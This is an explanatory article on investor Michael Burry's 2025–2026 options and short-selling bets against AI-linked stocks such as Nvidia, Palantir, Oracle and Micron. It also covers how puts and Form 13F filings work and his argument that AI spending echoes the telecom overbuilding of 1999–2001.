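# Michael Burry's bets against AI stocks

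## Who is Michael Burry, and how can an investor profit from a falling share price?

Michael Burry is an American investor and former physician who became famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis. Since 2025 he has been betting that shares in companies linked to artificial intelligence (AI) will fall. He argues that the AI boom is a bubble, a period when prices rise well above what the assets' likely earnings justify and later fall back. In October 2026 news outlets reported that he held options against the chip designer Nvidia, the memory-chip maker Micron, the data-analysis company Palantir and others. AI shares fell sharply in November, and he sold most of those options.

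"AI stocks" is a loose label. It usually covers Nvidia and other chip companies, software sellers such as Palantir, and the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) is the chip companies' revenue, so the shares tend to rise and fall together. Burry's list is similar. He named Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle as the big public spenders and put Nvidia at the centre as their supplier, according to *Michael Burry's New Venture Is Substack "Cassandra Unchained"*, from the economics blog Economist Writing Every Day. These companies have a large effect on the whole US market. BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Michael Burry of 'Big Short' fame deregisters Scion Asset Management* (2025) cites a J.P. Morgan Asset Management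 estimate that AI-related stocks had produced 75% of the returns of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, since November 2022.

### The bet against subprime mortgages

Burry trained as a doctor at Vanderbilt University and was a resident physician at Stanford in the late 1990s, when he was already writing about shares on his own website. In the lecture *Missteps to Mayhem*, Burry (2011) recalled leaving medicine with $145,000 of debt and no clients. In 2000 he started Scion Capital, a hedge fund (a private investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions).

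By 2003 Burry was worried about housing. Lenders had begun offering interest-only loans to subprime borrowers, those with the weakest credit, and banks were bundling the loans into bonds and selling them to investors. Burry read the bonds' regulatory filings, which described the underlying loans. By the summer of 2005, interest-only loans often made up more than 40% of a subprime bundle, up from 10% a year earlier. Lenders then introduced an even looser loan that let borrowers pay almost nothing each month while the unpaid interest was added to their debt. Burry reasoned that such loans made sense only while house prices kept rising, and that prices could not keep rising once lenders had no easier terms left to offer. He expected the crisis no later than 2007, because the low introductory rates on most of the new loans would have expired by then.

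Burry used credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a borrower's default and rise in price as the perceived risk grows. The buyer doesn't have to own the debt, so a swap can simply be a bet that a borrower will default. Burry bought his first swaps from Deutsche Bank in May 2005. He ended up with swaps insuring about $1.8 billion of mortgage bonds and another $6.6 billion of corporate debt, including that of the insurer AIG and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. He paid far less for the swaps than the amount of debt they insured.

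The following year, Burry's swaps lost value on paper because the market price of insuring mortgage bonds kept falling, even though house prices had slipped and early defaults were at record levels. Angry clients asked for their money back. He moved the mortgage swaps into a separate account that clients could not withdraw from and laid off staff. He also sold billions of dollars' worth of the corporate swaps in what he called a fire sale, many of them for less than a tenth of a cent per dollar of debt insured. The remaining swaps began to pay in 2007. Burry wrote in *I Saw a Looming Crisis, Why Not the Fed?*, an opinion article that RealClearMarkets carried in 2010, that he sold most of the swaps during 2007 and the rest in early 2008. He closed Scion Capital in 2008.

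According to MoneyWeek's *The world's greatest investors*, the clients who stayed made $700 million in total and Burry made $100 million. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *These Doctors Mean Business* gives $750 million for the clients. The 489% return often quoted in accounts of the bet covers the fund's whole life from November 2000 to June 2008, including several years of ordinary stock picking, so it overstates the return from the mortgage trade alone. Michael Lewis told the story in his 2010 book *The Big Short*, and Christian Bale played Burry in the 2015 film.

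Burry was right about the housing market but nearly lost the trade in 2006, because the payoff took longer than his clients were willing to wait. Anyone weighing his later bets should probably consider that near-failure as well as his success in 2007.

### From hedge fund to newsletter

Burry opened a second fund, Scion Asset Management, in 2013. It was small by industry standards, with $155 million under management in March 2025. On October 27, 2025, he told its investors that he would sell the holdings and return their money by the end of December, apart from a small sum held back for audit and tax. He explained that his view of what securities were worth had not been "in sync with the markets" for some time (Vergara, 2025, *The Big Short's Michael Burry shutters hedge fund*). Scion's registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, ended on November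 10.

Some commentators saw this as a protest. Bruno Schneller of Erlen Capital Management told reporters that Burry was stepping away from a game he thought was rigged. The letter is humbler in tone and ends with an apology.

Two weeks later Burry launched a paid newsletter, Cassandra Unchained, named after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. "I am not retired," he wrote (Investing.com, *Michael Burry launches Substack newsletter after closing hedge fund*, 2025). He complained on its "About" page that the rules on managing other people's money had "effectively muzzled" him (quoted in Webull, *I Paid for Michael Burry's New $400 Substack*). A subscription cost $39 a month or $379 a year. Investing.com counted more than 21,000 subscribers at the launch. The blog Economist Writing Every Day counted 26,000 and estimated an income of $9.9 million a year, assuming that all of them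 paid, which may be too generous for the first week. By June 2026, though, the newsletter directory Reletter listed *Cassandra Unchained* with tens of thousands of paying readers, so Burry earns money from writing about a crash as well as from betting on one.

### Short sales and put options

Most investors can gain only when a share rises. Someone who expects a fall can act on it in two common ways. To illustrate both, suppose a share trades at $200.

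A short sale means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. For example, a short seller might borrow 100 shares through a broker and sell them at $200 each, for $20,000. If the price drops to $120, the short seller buys 100 shares for $12,000, returns them to the lender and keeps $8,000, less the borrowing fee and any dividends paid in the meantime. If the price rises to $300 instead, buying the shares back costs $30,000 and the loss is $10,000. At $600, the loss is $40,000. The possible loss is unlimited because there is no limit to how high a share price can go. The broker also demands collateral, and more of it as the price rises. A short seller who cannot supply it has to buy the shares back at the higher price and take the loss, even if the price collapses a month later.

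A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a set date. The buyer pays a premium for this right. Suppose a put with a strike price of $150 costs $5 a share. Options trade in contracts on 100 shares, so one contract costs $500. If the share stands at $120 on the last day, the owner can buy 100 shares for $12,000 and use the put to sell them for $15,000, gaining $3,000, or $2,500 after the premium. In practice, the owner would sell the put itself, which would then be worth the same $3,000. If the share ends above $150, the put expires worthless because shares can be sold for more on the market.

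| Share price on the last day | One put, strike price $150, bought for $500 | Short sale of 100 shares at $200, before fees |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | gain of $2,500 | gain of $8,000 |
| $160 | loss of $500 | gain of $4,000 |
| $300 | loss of $500 | loss of $10,000 |

The put buyer can never lose more than the $500 premium, which is the main attraction for someone betting against shares that have been soaring. In the middle row, the share has fallen by a fifth to $160. The short seller has made $4,000, but the put buyer has lost the whole premium despite being right about the direction. To make a profit on the last day, the put buyer needs the share to be below $145, a fall of more than 27%.

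Per dollar staked, however, the put produces much larger gains and losses. At a share price of $120, its profit is five times its cost. Sixteen contracts, bought for $8,000, would make $40,000 at $120 and lose the full $8,000 at $160.

Puts also lose value as time passes, which traders call time decay. With the share at $200, a right to sell at $150 has no immediate use, so the whole $5 is payment for the chance of a deep fall before the put expires. Each week without such a fall leaves less time for one. If the share stays at $200, the put might fetch $3 after a while, then $1, and finally nothing. A short sale has no expiry date, so it can run for as long as the seller can provide the collateral and the lender does not recall the shares.

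A put with a strike price far below the market is cheap for the same reason. Shares seldom lose a quarter of their value within a few months, so the option's seller will usually keep the premium and pay out nothing. A buyer who makes the $500 bet ten times spends $5,000. If nine of the puts expire worthless, the tenth recovers that money only if its share ends at or below $100, half the starting price. Someone who regularly buys such options takes many small losses while waiting for one large gain, and loses money overall if that gain comes too late or is too small.

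The owner does not have to wait until the last day. If the share fell to $170 with some months left, it would be much more likely than before to fall below $150, and the put might trade at around $10. The buyer could then sell it for $1,000, doubling the money, even though the share stayed well above the strike price. An option can gain value simply because traders have become more nervous. To tell whether a bet made money, one therefore has to know when the owner sold as well as the strike price.

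A call option, the reverse of a put, is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. It gains value when the share rises. Most buyers use calls to bet on a rise, but a short seller can use them as insurance. Someone who has sold a share short at $200 and owns a call with a strike price of $220 can buy the share back at $220 however high it goes, which limits the loss. Burry has used calls as a looser hedge, buying them on a different company from the ones he had shorted. Prior (2026), in *Michael Burry Buys (NASDAQ: NVDA) Calls As A Hedge*, reported that in August 2026, shortly before Nvidia published its results, he bought Nvidia calls running to December while enlarging his short positions in Oracle, Palantir, the cloud company Nebius and the machinery maker Caterpillar. Good results from Nvidia would probably have lifted the other shares and hurt the short positions, but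 gains on the calls would have made up part of the loss. This protection works only if Nvidia's shares and the others move together.

### Notional value and Form 13F

The put in the example cost $500 but covers 100 shares worth $20,000. The market value of the shares an option covers is called its notional value, and it is usually far more than the option cost. Here it is 40 times as much. The distinction matters because large investment managers must list certain US holdings each quarter on the SEC's Form 13F, and a manager who owned this put would enter it at its notional value of $20,000.

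The SEC's staff set out the rules in *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026). Managers must file if they control at least $100 million of the securities on an official list, which consists mainly of shares traded on US exchanges but also includes some options. Within 45 days of the end of the quarter, they report what they held on its last day. For an option, they state whether it is a put or a call, but most of the entry describes the underlying shares. The entry omits the premium. WTOP's *7 Michael Burry Stocks and Bearish Bets to Watch* (2025) points out that it also omits the strike price and expiry date, which are needed to work out what the option is worth.

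Managers leave short sales out of a 13F and do not subtract them from the holdings they report. A fund that owns a million shares of a company and has sold two million short will therefore appear to be betting that the price will rise. Managers also leave out options they have sold. A put buyer can recover part of the premium by selling a second put with a lower strike price, which gives up any further profit if the shares fall below that price. On a 13F, this more cautious bet looks the same as buying the first put alone.

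Burry's filings have misled readers in this way. In 2023, one of them listed puts on two funds that track the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, and journalists reported that he had bet $1.6 billion on a crash. In *Burry's Latest Bearish Bet*, tastylive, which produces market commentary for options traders, estimated what the puts were actually worth. They covered two million shares of each fund. tastylive assumed strike prices close to the market and a December expiry date, which made the puts worth about $15 a share, or $30 million per fund. The total of $60 million is under 4% of the reported figure, and tastylive thought it was at the high end. The strike prices and expiry date were guesses, so the estimate could be well off, but no reasonable guess would bring it close to $1.6 billion.

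Scion's last 13F, filed on November 3, 2025, has the same problem. It totaled $1.38 billion, though the firm had been managing $155 million in the spring. Options made up about 95% of the total, all at notional value, and the $1.1 billion that the press reported as Burry's bet against AI was the portion in puts. In the newsletter post *Short Thoughts May 10, 2026*, Burry (2026) said reporters who "misread regulatory filings" had credited him with billion-dollar short positions over the years. He is right about the arithmetic, but he also said he has kept most of his money in ordinary shares for almost his entire career, except from 2005 to 2008, which is harder to check because a 13F would not have listed his short sales.

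Burry may no longer have to file 13Fs. The SEC exempts a person who trades only for his or her own account, however large it is. Ending Scion's registration did not in itself remove the duty to file, because the $100 million test also applies to unregistered managers. Since November 2025, the public has learned about Burry's trades mostly from his newsletter, Cassandra Unchained, and from journalists who subscribe to it. In the newsletter he can give the strike prices and dates that a 13F leaves out, but he can also omit whatever he likes, and he has no deadline for disclosing a sale.

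## Which AI stocks did Burry bet against, and how large were the bets?

Burry's bets against AI companies became public on November 3, 2025, when Scion filed its last 13F, covering its holdings on September 30. Scion owned puts on 5 million Palantir shares (notional value $912.1 million) and 1 million Nvidia shares (notional value $186.6 million), according to InsiderSet's *Michael Burry*, a compilation of the fund's filings. It also owned calls, which are bets that a stock will rise, on the drugmaker Pfizer and the oilfield company Halliburton.

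The puts on Palantir and Nvidia were recent, as Scion had reported no puts on June 30. It had held calls on Meta and on ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, and both companies stood to gain from the AI boom. Burry had bet against chip companies earlier, with puts on a semiconductor fund in September 2023 and on 900,000 Nvidia shares in March 2025. But in the filing for March, Scion said that its puts might be a hedge for holdings it did not have to report. Rogelberg (2025) noted in *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry follows up cryptic AI bubble warning* that Scion left that statement out in November. The omission suggests, but does not prove, that he was now betting outright on a fall.

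### The "$1.1 billion bet"

The two notional values add up to $1.1 billion, and many journalists reported that sum as the amount Burry had bet. Rogelberg wrote that Scion had bought "more than $1 billion in put options". Rim (2025), in *Michael Burry, of “Big Short” fame, discloses options bets against Nvidia*, at first reported the value of the underlying shares as the size of the bet, and the outlet corrected the article on November 13. A 13F omits what an option cost, so nobody could have learned the size of the bet from the filing.

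Burry disclosed that he had paid about $9.2 million for the right to sell 5 million Palantir shares at $50 each in 2027, Investing.com reported in *’Big Short’ Michael Burry de-registers Scion Asset Management* (2025). That is $1.84 a share for a stock that traded at about $182 at the end of September, so the puts cost 1% of the figure in the headlines. They were still a substantial bet for Scion, at around 6% of the $155 million in assets that Hedgeweek says the fund had in March 2025.

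His possible gain was also much smaller than the headlines implied. If Palantir's shares had become worthless, the puts would have paid $50 on each of 5 million shares, or $250 million. If he held them until they expired, he would make a profit only if the share price fell below $48.16, a drop of about 74%. By contrast, someone who had sold $912 million of Palantir shares short would have made about $9 million from a 1% fall.

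Burry did not say at the time what the Nvidia puts had cost, so the total cost is unknown. It could not have been close to $1.1 billion, because Scion did not have that much money.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, responded on CNBC the day after the filing. "The two companies he's shorting are the ones making all the money," Karp said. He called it "bats–t crazy" to bet against chips and "ontology", Palantir's name for the part of its software that connects a customer's data to the real things the data describe. Burry answered on X that Karp "cannot crack a simple 13F", according to Particle.news' *Michael Burry Rebukes Palantir’s Alex Karp After $1.1 Billion AI Options Bet*.

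Burry was right that people had misread the filing, but that doesn't address Karp's point about profits. Karp's point is weaker than it sounds, because a very profitable company can still be a poor investment if its shares cost too much.

### Why Burry chose Nvidia and Oracle over Microsoft and Meta

After Scion's registration ended, Burry disclosed his trades in his newsletter. On January 9, 2026, he told subscribers that he owned puts on Oracle, the database company that had borrowed heavily to build data centres, and that he had also shorted its shares sometime in the previous six months. He gave no strike price, date or amount, according to Bloomberg's *Investor Michael Burry reveals options bet against Oracle* (Reinicke and Wittenstein, 2026). He wrote that he did not know why Oracle was spending the money, but suggested it might be ego.

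In the same post he explained why he was not betting against the biggest spenders. "If I short Meta, I'm also shorting its social media and advertising dominance," he wrote, and he made the same argument about Alphabet, because of Google's search engine, and Microsoft, because of its office software. He expected all three to cut their spending eventually, take losses on what they had overbuilt and remain dominant in their main businesses. He said he would short OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at a valuation of $500 billion, but its shares did not trade on a stock exchange.

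Nvidia appealed to Burry partly because it was the most concentrated bet on AI spending. It was also "the most loved, and least doubted" of the AI companies, he wrote, so its puts were cheaper than those of companies that more people expected to fall. A buyer who thought the crowd was wrong could therefore pay a lower premium for the same possible gain.

Some of Burry's bets were not purely against AI. By the summer he had sold short Caterpillar, which makes most of its machines for construction, mining and energy. He also bought puts on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are among the largest companies in that index, so the puts were partly a bet against the three companies he had said he would leave alone.

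### The trades from April to early September 2026

On April 10 Burry disclosed that he had bought more Nvidia puts, with a $115 strike price and a January 2027 expiry. He already owned $100 puts expiring the same month. He had considered shorting the stock instead, because high "implied volatility" (the size of future price swings that traders expect, inferred from option prices) made options expensive. He chose puts to limit his possible loss. *‘The Big Short’ Burry Adds Nvidia Puts, Buys GameStop, JD.com, Alibaba* (Suresh, 2026) quotes his estimate that the puts cost about 3% of notional value. He reasoned that a short seller could easily pay that much just to borrow the shares if Nvidia started to fall hard.

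The iShares Semiconductor ETF (SOXX), which holds about 30 chip companies, then gained more than 40% in April, its best month on record. Burry bought puts on it with a strike price of $330, expiring in January 2027, and bought more in early May. He added puts expiring in March 2027 on QQQ, at $525, and on Nvidia, at $125. Malik (2026) reported in *Michael Burry Makes Strong Bet On Big Tech, Semis Falling In 2027* that he sold Palantir shares short at $147 on May 4, hours before the company published its quarterly results. Burry wrote, among other things, that he was "shorting the CEO."

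A month later, in *MEGA Trading Post/Short Thoughts Mash-Up June 2, 2026*, he repeated that he keeps most of his money in shares. He considers short selling very risky and not very rewarding, since a short seller can make at most 100%, and only if the share becomes worthless. A prudent short seller, he wrote, cuts losses quickly and "ought not double down". He also said that he had used heavy leverage (controlling a position much larger than the money put into it) for a short position only once in his life, against mortgages in the 2000s. Within days or weeks he had halved the Palantir short sale, according to the Miami Herald.

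He nonetheless sold more companies short over the summer. The first was Caterpillar, at $1,060.98 a share on June 30. Its shares had risen 172% in a year, helped by demand for generators from data centres that cannot get enough power from the grid. *Michael Burry just shorted Caterpillar’s 172% AI rally* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted Sergey Glinyanov, an analyst at Freedom Broker, who thought Burry had missed a lasting change in how data centres get their electricity. But Glinyanov's firm also considered the shares expensive, with a price target of $910, 14% below the price at which Burry had sold.

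Burry sold Micron short on July 2 at about $1,052. By early August he had also shorted Nebius, which rents out AI computing power, and more shares of Oracle and Palantir. He wrote that the Nebius and Oracle trades were "like shooting fish in a barrel", according to SentiSense's *Michael Burry Warns Market Calm May Signal Trouble Ahead*. On August 12 he added to three of the short sales, and *Nasdaq Index* (Hyerczyk, 2026) lists the prices. The table compares his selling prices with the August 25 share prices from INDmoney (2026), an investing website.

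| Company | Sold short at | Added on August 12 at | Price on August 25 | Result of the sale in the second column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar | $1,060.98 (June 30) | – | about $811 | gain of 24% |
| Micron | about $1,052 (July 2) | $924 | about $910 | gain of 13% |
| Oracle | $144.63 (by early August) | $152 | about $142 | gain of 2% |
| Palantir | $175 (by early August) | – | about $176 | loss of 1% |
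| Nebius | $211.77 (by early August) | $247 | – | loss of 17% by August 12 |

Burry's bets against Caterpillar and Micron had gone well by late August, but the others had made little or lost money. He added to his bet against Nebius after the stock had risen 17% against him, and to his bet against Oracle after a 5% rise. Unless the additions were small, they are hard to reconcile with his advice in June against doubling down.

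Oracle was probably Burry's best trade of the year up to then. In mid-July its shares fell to $121.50, about 65% below their record high of $345.72. Burry sold half of his puts, which had strike prices in the low-to-mid $100s and expiry dates in January 2027, because the position had grown "too big". Some outlets reported that he had given up the bet entirely, but he wrote on X, "This is fake news. I covered half because winning," according to Investing.com's *Burry covers half of his Oracle short bet* (2026). He sold the shares short again a few weeks later at $144.63, 19% above the July low.

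Over the same weeks, he bought more puts on Nvidia, with strike prices in the low $100s and expiry dates in December 2026 and June 2027. He also bought more puts on Palantir, expiring in December 2026 and March 2027. In late August, he bought December calls on Nvidia, which Webull (2026) described as a hedge against his bearish position.

In a post on September 9, Burry said he had reduced every position in his portfolio, was holding some cash, and had closed his Nvidia and Palantir puts expiring in December 2026 without replacing them with later ones. Long Yue, a reporter for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, wrote in *A Signal to Retreat?* (2026) that Burry wanted to avoid the rapid time decay of a put's last months. Burry kept his 2027 puts on Palantir and QQQ. His three largest bearish bets were now against Oracle, Palantir and Nebius, followed by Nvidia and the semiconductor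 fund.

### The post of September 28, 2026

Burry's caution ended later in September, when he increased his short sales of Micron, Nebius and the semiconductor fund. On September 28 he announced, "As of today, put options completely replaced my short positions," as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Michael Burry Swapped Shorts for Micron Puts*. He now had puts on Nvidia, Micron, Palantir, Nebius, Oracle, Caterpillar, the semiconductor fund and the Nasdaq-100 index. He also ended a short sale of CoreWeave, another company that rents out AI computing power, and opened a bet against the insurer MetLife.

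*The AI Bubble May Burst "Earlier Than Expected"* (Long Yue, 2026) gives several of the strike prices and dates. Burry described most of the strike prices only roughly, so the last column of the table is approximate. Where a strike price is a range, the calculation uses $150 for Nvidia, $105 for Palantir and 24,500 for the Nasdaq-100.

| Puts on | Strike price | Expiry | Recent market price | Fall needed to reach the strike price |
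|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | mid-$100s | September 2027 | about $208 (August 25) | 28% |
| Micron | about $500 | June 2027 | $1,065 (September 29) | 53% |
| Palantir | low $100s | September 2027 | about $176 (August 25) | 40% |
| Nebius | below $100 | June 2027 | $247 (August 12) | 60% or more |
| Semiconductor fund (SOXX) | just over $400 | September 2027 | about $506 (August 25) | 20% |
| Nasdaq-100 index | 24,000s | – | about 30,560 (late September) | 20% |

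Some of the market prices are at least a month older than the post. Technology shares rose overall in the meantime, and the Nasdaq Composite closed at a record in the week before the post, so the actual distances for Nvidia and the semiconductor fund were probably somewhat larger.

The strike prices imply quite different forecasts. A 20% fall in the Nasdaq-100 would be an ordinary bear market, defined as a drop of at least 20% from a recent high. Micron would have to lose more than half its value in under nine months for the puts on its stock to pay out at expiry. Burry's new Palantir puts were less extreme than the ones he bought in 2025, with a strike price about 40% below the market rather than 73%.

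When Burry replaced short sales with puts, he limited his losses and increased the possible return on each dollar, but he needed a deeper fall by a fixed date. Suppose Micron fell from $1,065 to $600 by June 2027. A short seller would make $465 a share, or 44%, but someone who held a $500 put until it expired would lose the entire premium. If Micron instead rose to $1,520, the average target among the analysts Ehsan cites, the short seller would lose $455 a share and the put owner would lose only the premium. Burry could still profit from a smaller fall by selling the puts before they expired.

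Timing was the main one of three reasons he gave for the switch. "Fundamentally, I am moving timelines up. As such, I want more leverage," he wrote. He also thought options were fairly cheap, because measures of expected price swings such as the VIX, an index calculated from options on the S&P 500, were unusually low. That may have been less true of Micron options. Ehsan cites the data provider Barchart, which observed that traders were paying noticeably more for protection against a fall in Micron than for a chance to gain from a rise.

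The third reason for part of the reshuffle was to record losses that would reduce his tax bill, though he said most of it came from research he had done over the weekend. At least one of his positions had probably lost money. Micron's rise to $1,065 by September 29 had wiped out the gain on the July sale and left the shares he had sold short at $924 in August at a 15% loss.

### Why he moved the date forward

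According to INDmoney, Burry's main forecast in August was that the AI boom would end in 2028, although he thought share prices might react sooner. By late September he had concluded that "the bubble in AI may burst sooner than later". Long Yue took this to mean a turning point could come as early as the summer of 2027. Long Yue seems to have inferred that date from the June 2027 expiry of the Micron and Nebius puts, since Burry's quoted words don't mention a month. His other puts expired in September 2027, which gave those bets more time to pay off.

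The post listed two pieces of weekend reading. The first was a report by Ares Management, a large investment firm that lends to companies. Ares argued that the boom depends on companies continuing their capital spending, and that AI revenue had not yet justified assuming they would. A single quarter of disappointing revenue might be enough to persuade a handful of company boards to put their money elsewhere. The second was an interview with Jason Chen, the chief executive of the computer maker Acer, who said that memory chips would return to their usual cycle of shortage and glut because Chinese factories kept adding capacity. If so, Micron's prices and profits would fall.

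Neither Ares's argument nor Chen's is strong evidence for a particular date, and both are compatible with the boom lasting until 2028. Ares described how a retreat could happen quickly once it began, but gave little indication of when it would start. Chen's comments were more relevant to timing, at least for Micron, but Acer buys memory chips and would benefit from lower prices. He also said that contract prices were still high, with some rising and others falling.

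Burry also changed his timeline more than once during the year. In May he said the market felt "like the last months of the 1999-2000 bubble", which suggests an end in 2026. By August he was talking about 2028, and in September he moved the date forward again. Perhaps in May he was describing share prices and in August the building of data centres, which could continue for a while after shares began to fall. But options have fixed expiry dates, so an investor who buys them needs to get the timing of share prices right. Since at least April, Burry had owned puts expiring in early 2027, well before his main forecast would have come due.

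Press reports in October described the positions from this post and added the carmaker Tesla to his targets. Tesla is only loosely an AI stock, because investors hope it will succeed in self-driving cars and robots. Burry had already been short Tesla shares in May and, according to INDmoney, closed a short position at a profit on August 13.

### How much money Burry had at stake in 2026

Burry wrote in a May 4 post, which Malik quotes, that his puts on the semiconductor fund, QQQ, Palantir, Nvidia and Oracle made up about 6.9% of his portfolio, "a little above my normal maximum". Short sales of Palantir and Tesla made up another 2.5%. If every put had expired worthless, he would have lost about 7% of his portfolio.

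The same 6.9% could still control many shares. If all the puts had cost 3% of notional value, as he estimated for the Nvidia puts in April, they would have covered shares worth about 2.3 times his whole portfolio. The real multiple could be very different, because premiums varied and the puts had changed in value since he bought them. Even so, the calculation shows how an investor can keep over 90% of a portfolio out of bearish bets and still make a large profit in a crash.

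By late August the bets had probably grown. INDmoney estimated his position against the semiconductor fund at roughly 7% of the portfolio and his QQQ puts at roughly 6%, which together exceed the total for May. The website pieced these numbers together from public accounts of the newsletter and may have mixed the value of shares sold short with the price of options, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

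Outsiders can't convert these percentages into dollars because Burry has not disclosed the size of his portfolio. The last official figure was for Scion and included client money that he has since returned. The puts he held in May would have been worth $6.9 million if his portfolio were worth $100 million, or $34.5 million if it were worth $500 million.

For most individual trades, not even a percentage is available. Burry told readers he had bought "a decent number" of his first puts on the semiconductor fund, IBTimes UK reported in *Michael Burry Bets Against Red-Hot Chip Stocks*, and in September he ranked his largest bets without giving their sizes. The number of puts he bought on September 28 and the premiums he paid are unknown. He no longer files a 13F, so there is no official record to confirm that he made the trades he described, or that he made them at the prices he gave.

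## Are companies building more AI capacity than customers will pay for?

Burry's main reason for expecting AI shares to fall is that companies are building far more computing capacity than customers will pay for. He made the case on November 23, 2025, in a newsletter essay called "The Cardinal Sign of a Bubble: Supply-Side Gluttony". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Past investment booms ended after companies had built far more than customers wanted.
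2. Large, profitable companies led some of those booms, so the profits of today's leaders do not make this one safe.
3. Spending on AI shows the same pattern.
4. Buyers will therefore cut their orders at some point, and their suppliers' profits and share prices will fall, above all Nvidia's.

Much of the evidence is historical. The essay charts earlier booms, including shale oil, housing and cloud computing, according to Webull, but Burry's main example is the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. He wrote that its problem was "catastrophically overbuilt supply and nowhere near enough demand" and that things are "just not so different this time", as quoted by Economist Writing Every Day. He pointed out that Microsoft, Intel, Dell and Cisco, all very profitable, drove the Nasdaq's rise then. People often remember the boom instead for websites that never made money. Burry also noted that the five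 big public spenders and several startups had promised to spend nearly $3 trillion on AI infrastructure over three years.

He is right that profits are no protection, since Cisco was making plenty of money in 1999. The first premise is weaker, because a list of booms that ended badly leaves out the ones that didn't. Even cloud computing, which is on his list, has worked out well for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Most of the dispute is about the third premise, because spending $3 trillion is too much only if customers won't pay for the AI capacity it buys.

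### Unused fibre and surplus routers, 1999 to 2001

In the late 1990s, telecom companies spent tens of billions of dollars laying fibre-optic cable. According to Divergent Compute's *Dark Fiber, Again*, they built years before they had customers under contract because they believed a forecast that internet traffic would keep doubling every 100 days. Most of the cable sat unused. Burry posted on X a page from a book that put the share of US telecoms capacity in use at less than 5%, according to *Why Michael Burry isn’t always right?*, a post on the community forum of the brokerage moomoo.

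The forecast was far too high. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold in a year and nearly 2,000-fold in three. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic was actually growing by 75% to 150% a year, or between 5-fold and 16-fold over three years, according to TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send dozens of separate light signals down a single strand, so each cable already in the ground could carry far more. The 5% figure therefore reflects both better technology and overbuilding.

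Some telecom companies overbuilt even though they had forecast demand correctly. NANOG's *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a post on a network engineers' forum by someone consulted in lawsuits after the crash, describes an undersea-cable business that planned for demand to double each year, and demand did double. But the company wrongly assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Rivals got all three, and the market filled with competitors.

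Cisco sold the routers and switches that direct data around these networks. *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Cisco's shares rose 3,800% between 1995 and 2000, making it the most valuable company in the world at about $560 billion, and then fell more than 80%. Cisco had expected sales to grow by 50% a year and had signed extended purchase commitments with suppliers to make sure it had enough parts. Then demand fell, and for the quarter ended in April 2001 Cisco reported a 30% drop in sales from the previous quarter and a $2.25 billion charge for surplus inventory. The company survived, as *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter* notes, but its shares took more than two decades to return to their March 2000 peak.

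### Nvidia's purchase commitments

Burry wrote in the essay that "once again there is a Cisco at the center of it all," and named Nvidia. Three months later he found a closer parallel in Nvidia's accounts. The company's purchase obligations (orders it has promised to pay for) had reached $95.2 billion, up from $16.1 billion a year earlier. Other supply agreements took the total to about $117 billion, nearly as much as the cash its operations brought in over the year, according to Barchart. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company had secured supply "further out in time than usual".

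Burry thought the increase in Nvidia's commitments was dangerous. "This is not business as usual. This is risk," he wrote, as quoted by Asianet Newsable. He compared it with Cisco's extended commitments of 2000 and 2001. He argued that Nvidia had chosen to commit itself as part of its business plan, and that the increase was not a temporary response to outside events such as export restrictions.

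The commitments have since more than tripled. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for that quarter and a gross margin of 74.8%, so the goods it sold cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than three years of production. The figure for the previous quarter was a little under three years, so the commitments are growing faster than the business.

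If Nvidia's costs instead keep growing by 20% a quarter, as its revenue just did, it would use up the $390 billion of commitments in less than two years. This calculation is rough because some of the commitments may not be for parts, but it shows how much Nvidia is relying on growth. If sales merely stopped rising, the company would be committed to buying far more than it needed for a long time.

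Nvidia keeps a much larger share of each sale as profit than Cisco did, which gives it more room to absorb a downturn. Burry acknowledged this, but he argued that Nvidia can charge high prices because chips are scarce, and that its margin "would likely revert quickly with a shift in demand". Nvidia already expects its margin to fall to 71% to 72% in the current quarter. Since it also expects record revenue of about $130 billion, rising costs are a likelier cause than the shift in demand Burry described. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next financial year.

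Large commitments are also a sensible response to a real shortage, because a chip company that can't get memory or factory time loses sales to one that can. The Cisco comparison is good evidence of how badly a slump would hurt Nvidia, but little evidence of whether a slump is coming. Judging that requires looking at the customers.

### What the hyperscalers are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is most of what they spent in all of 2024.

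| Year | Capital expenditure of the four companies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | calculated from Fitzgerald's comparison |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | sum of the companies' reported results |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion | the companies' forecasts in October |
| 2027 | perhaps $1 trillion | Fitzgerald's estimate |

None of the four companies had given a spending figure for 2027 by the end of October, but Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expected its spending to "increase significantly". Burry's total of nearly $3 trillion over three years would look about right if spending continued on this path, though his essay also counted Oracle and the startups, which the table leaves out.

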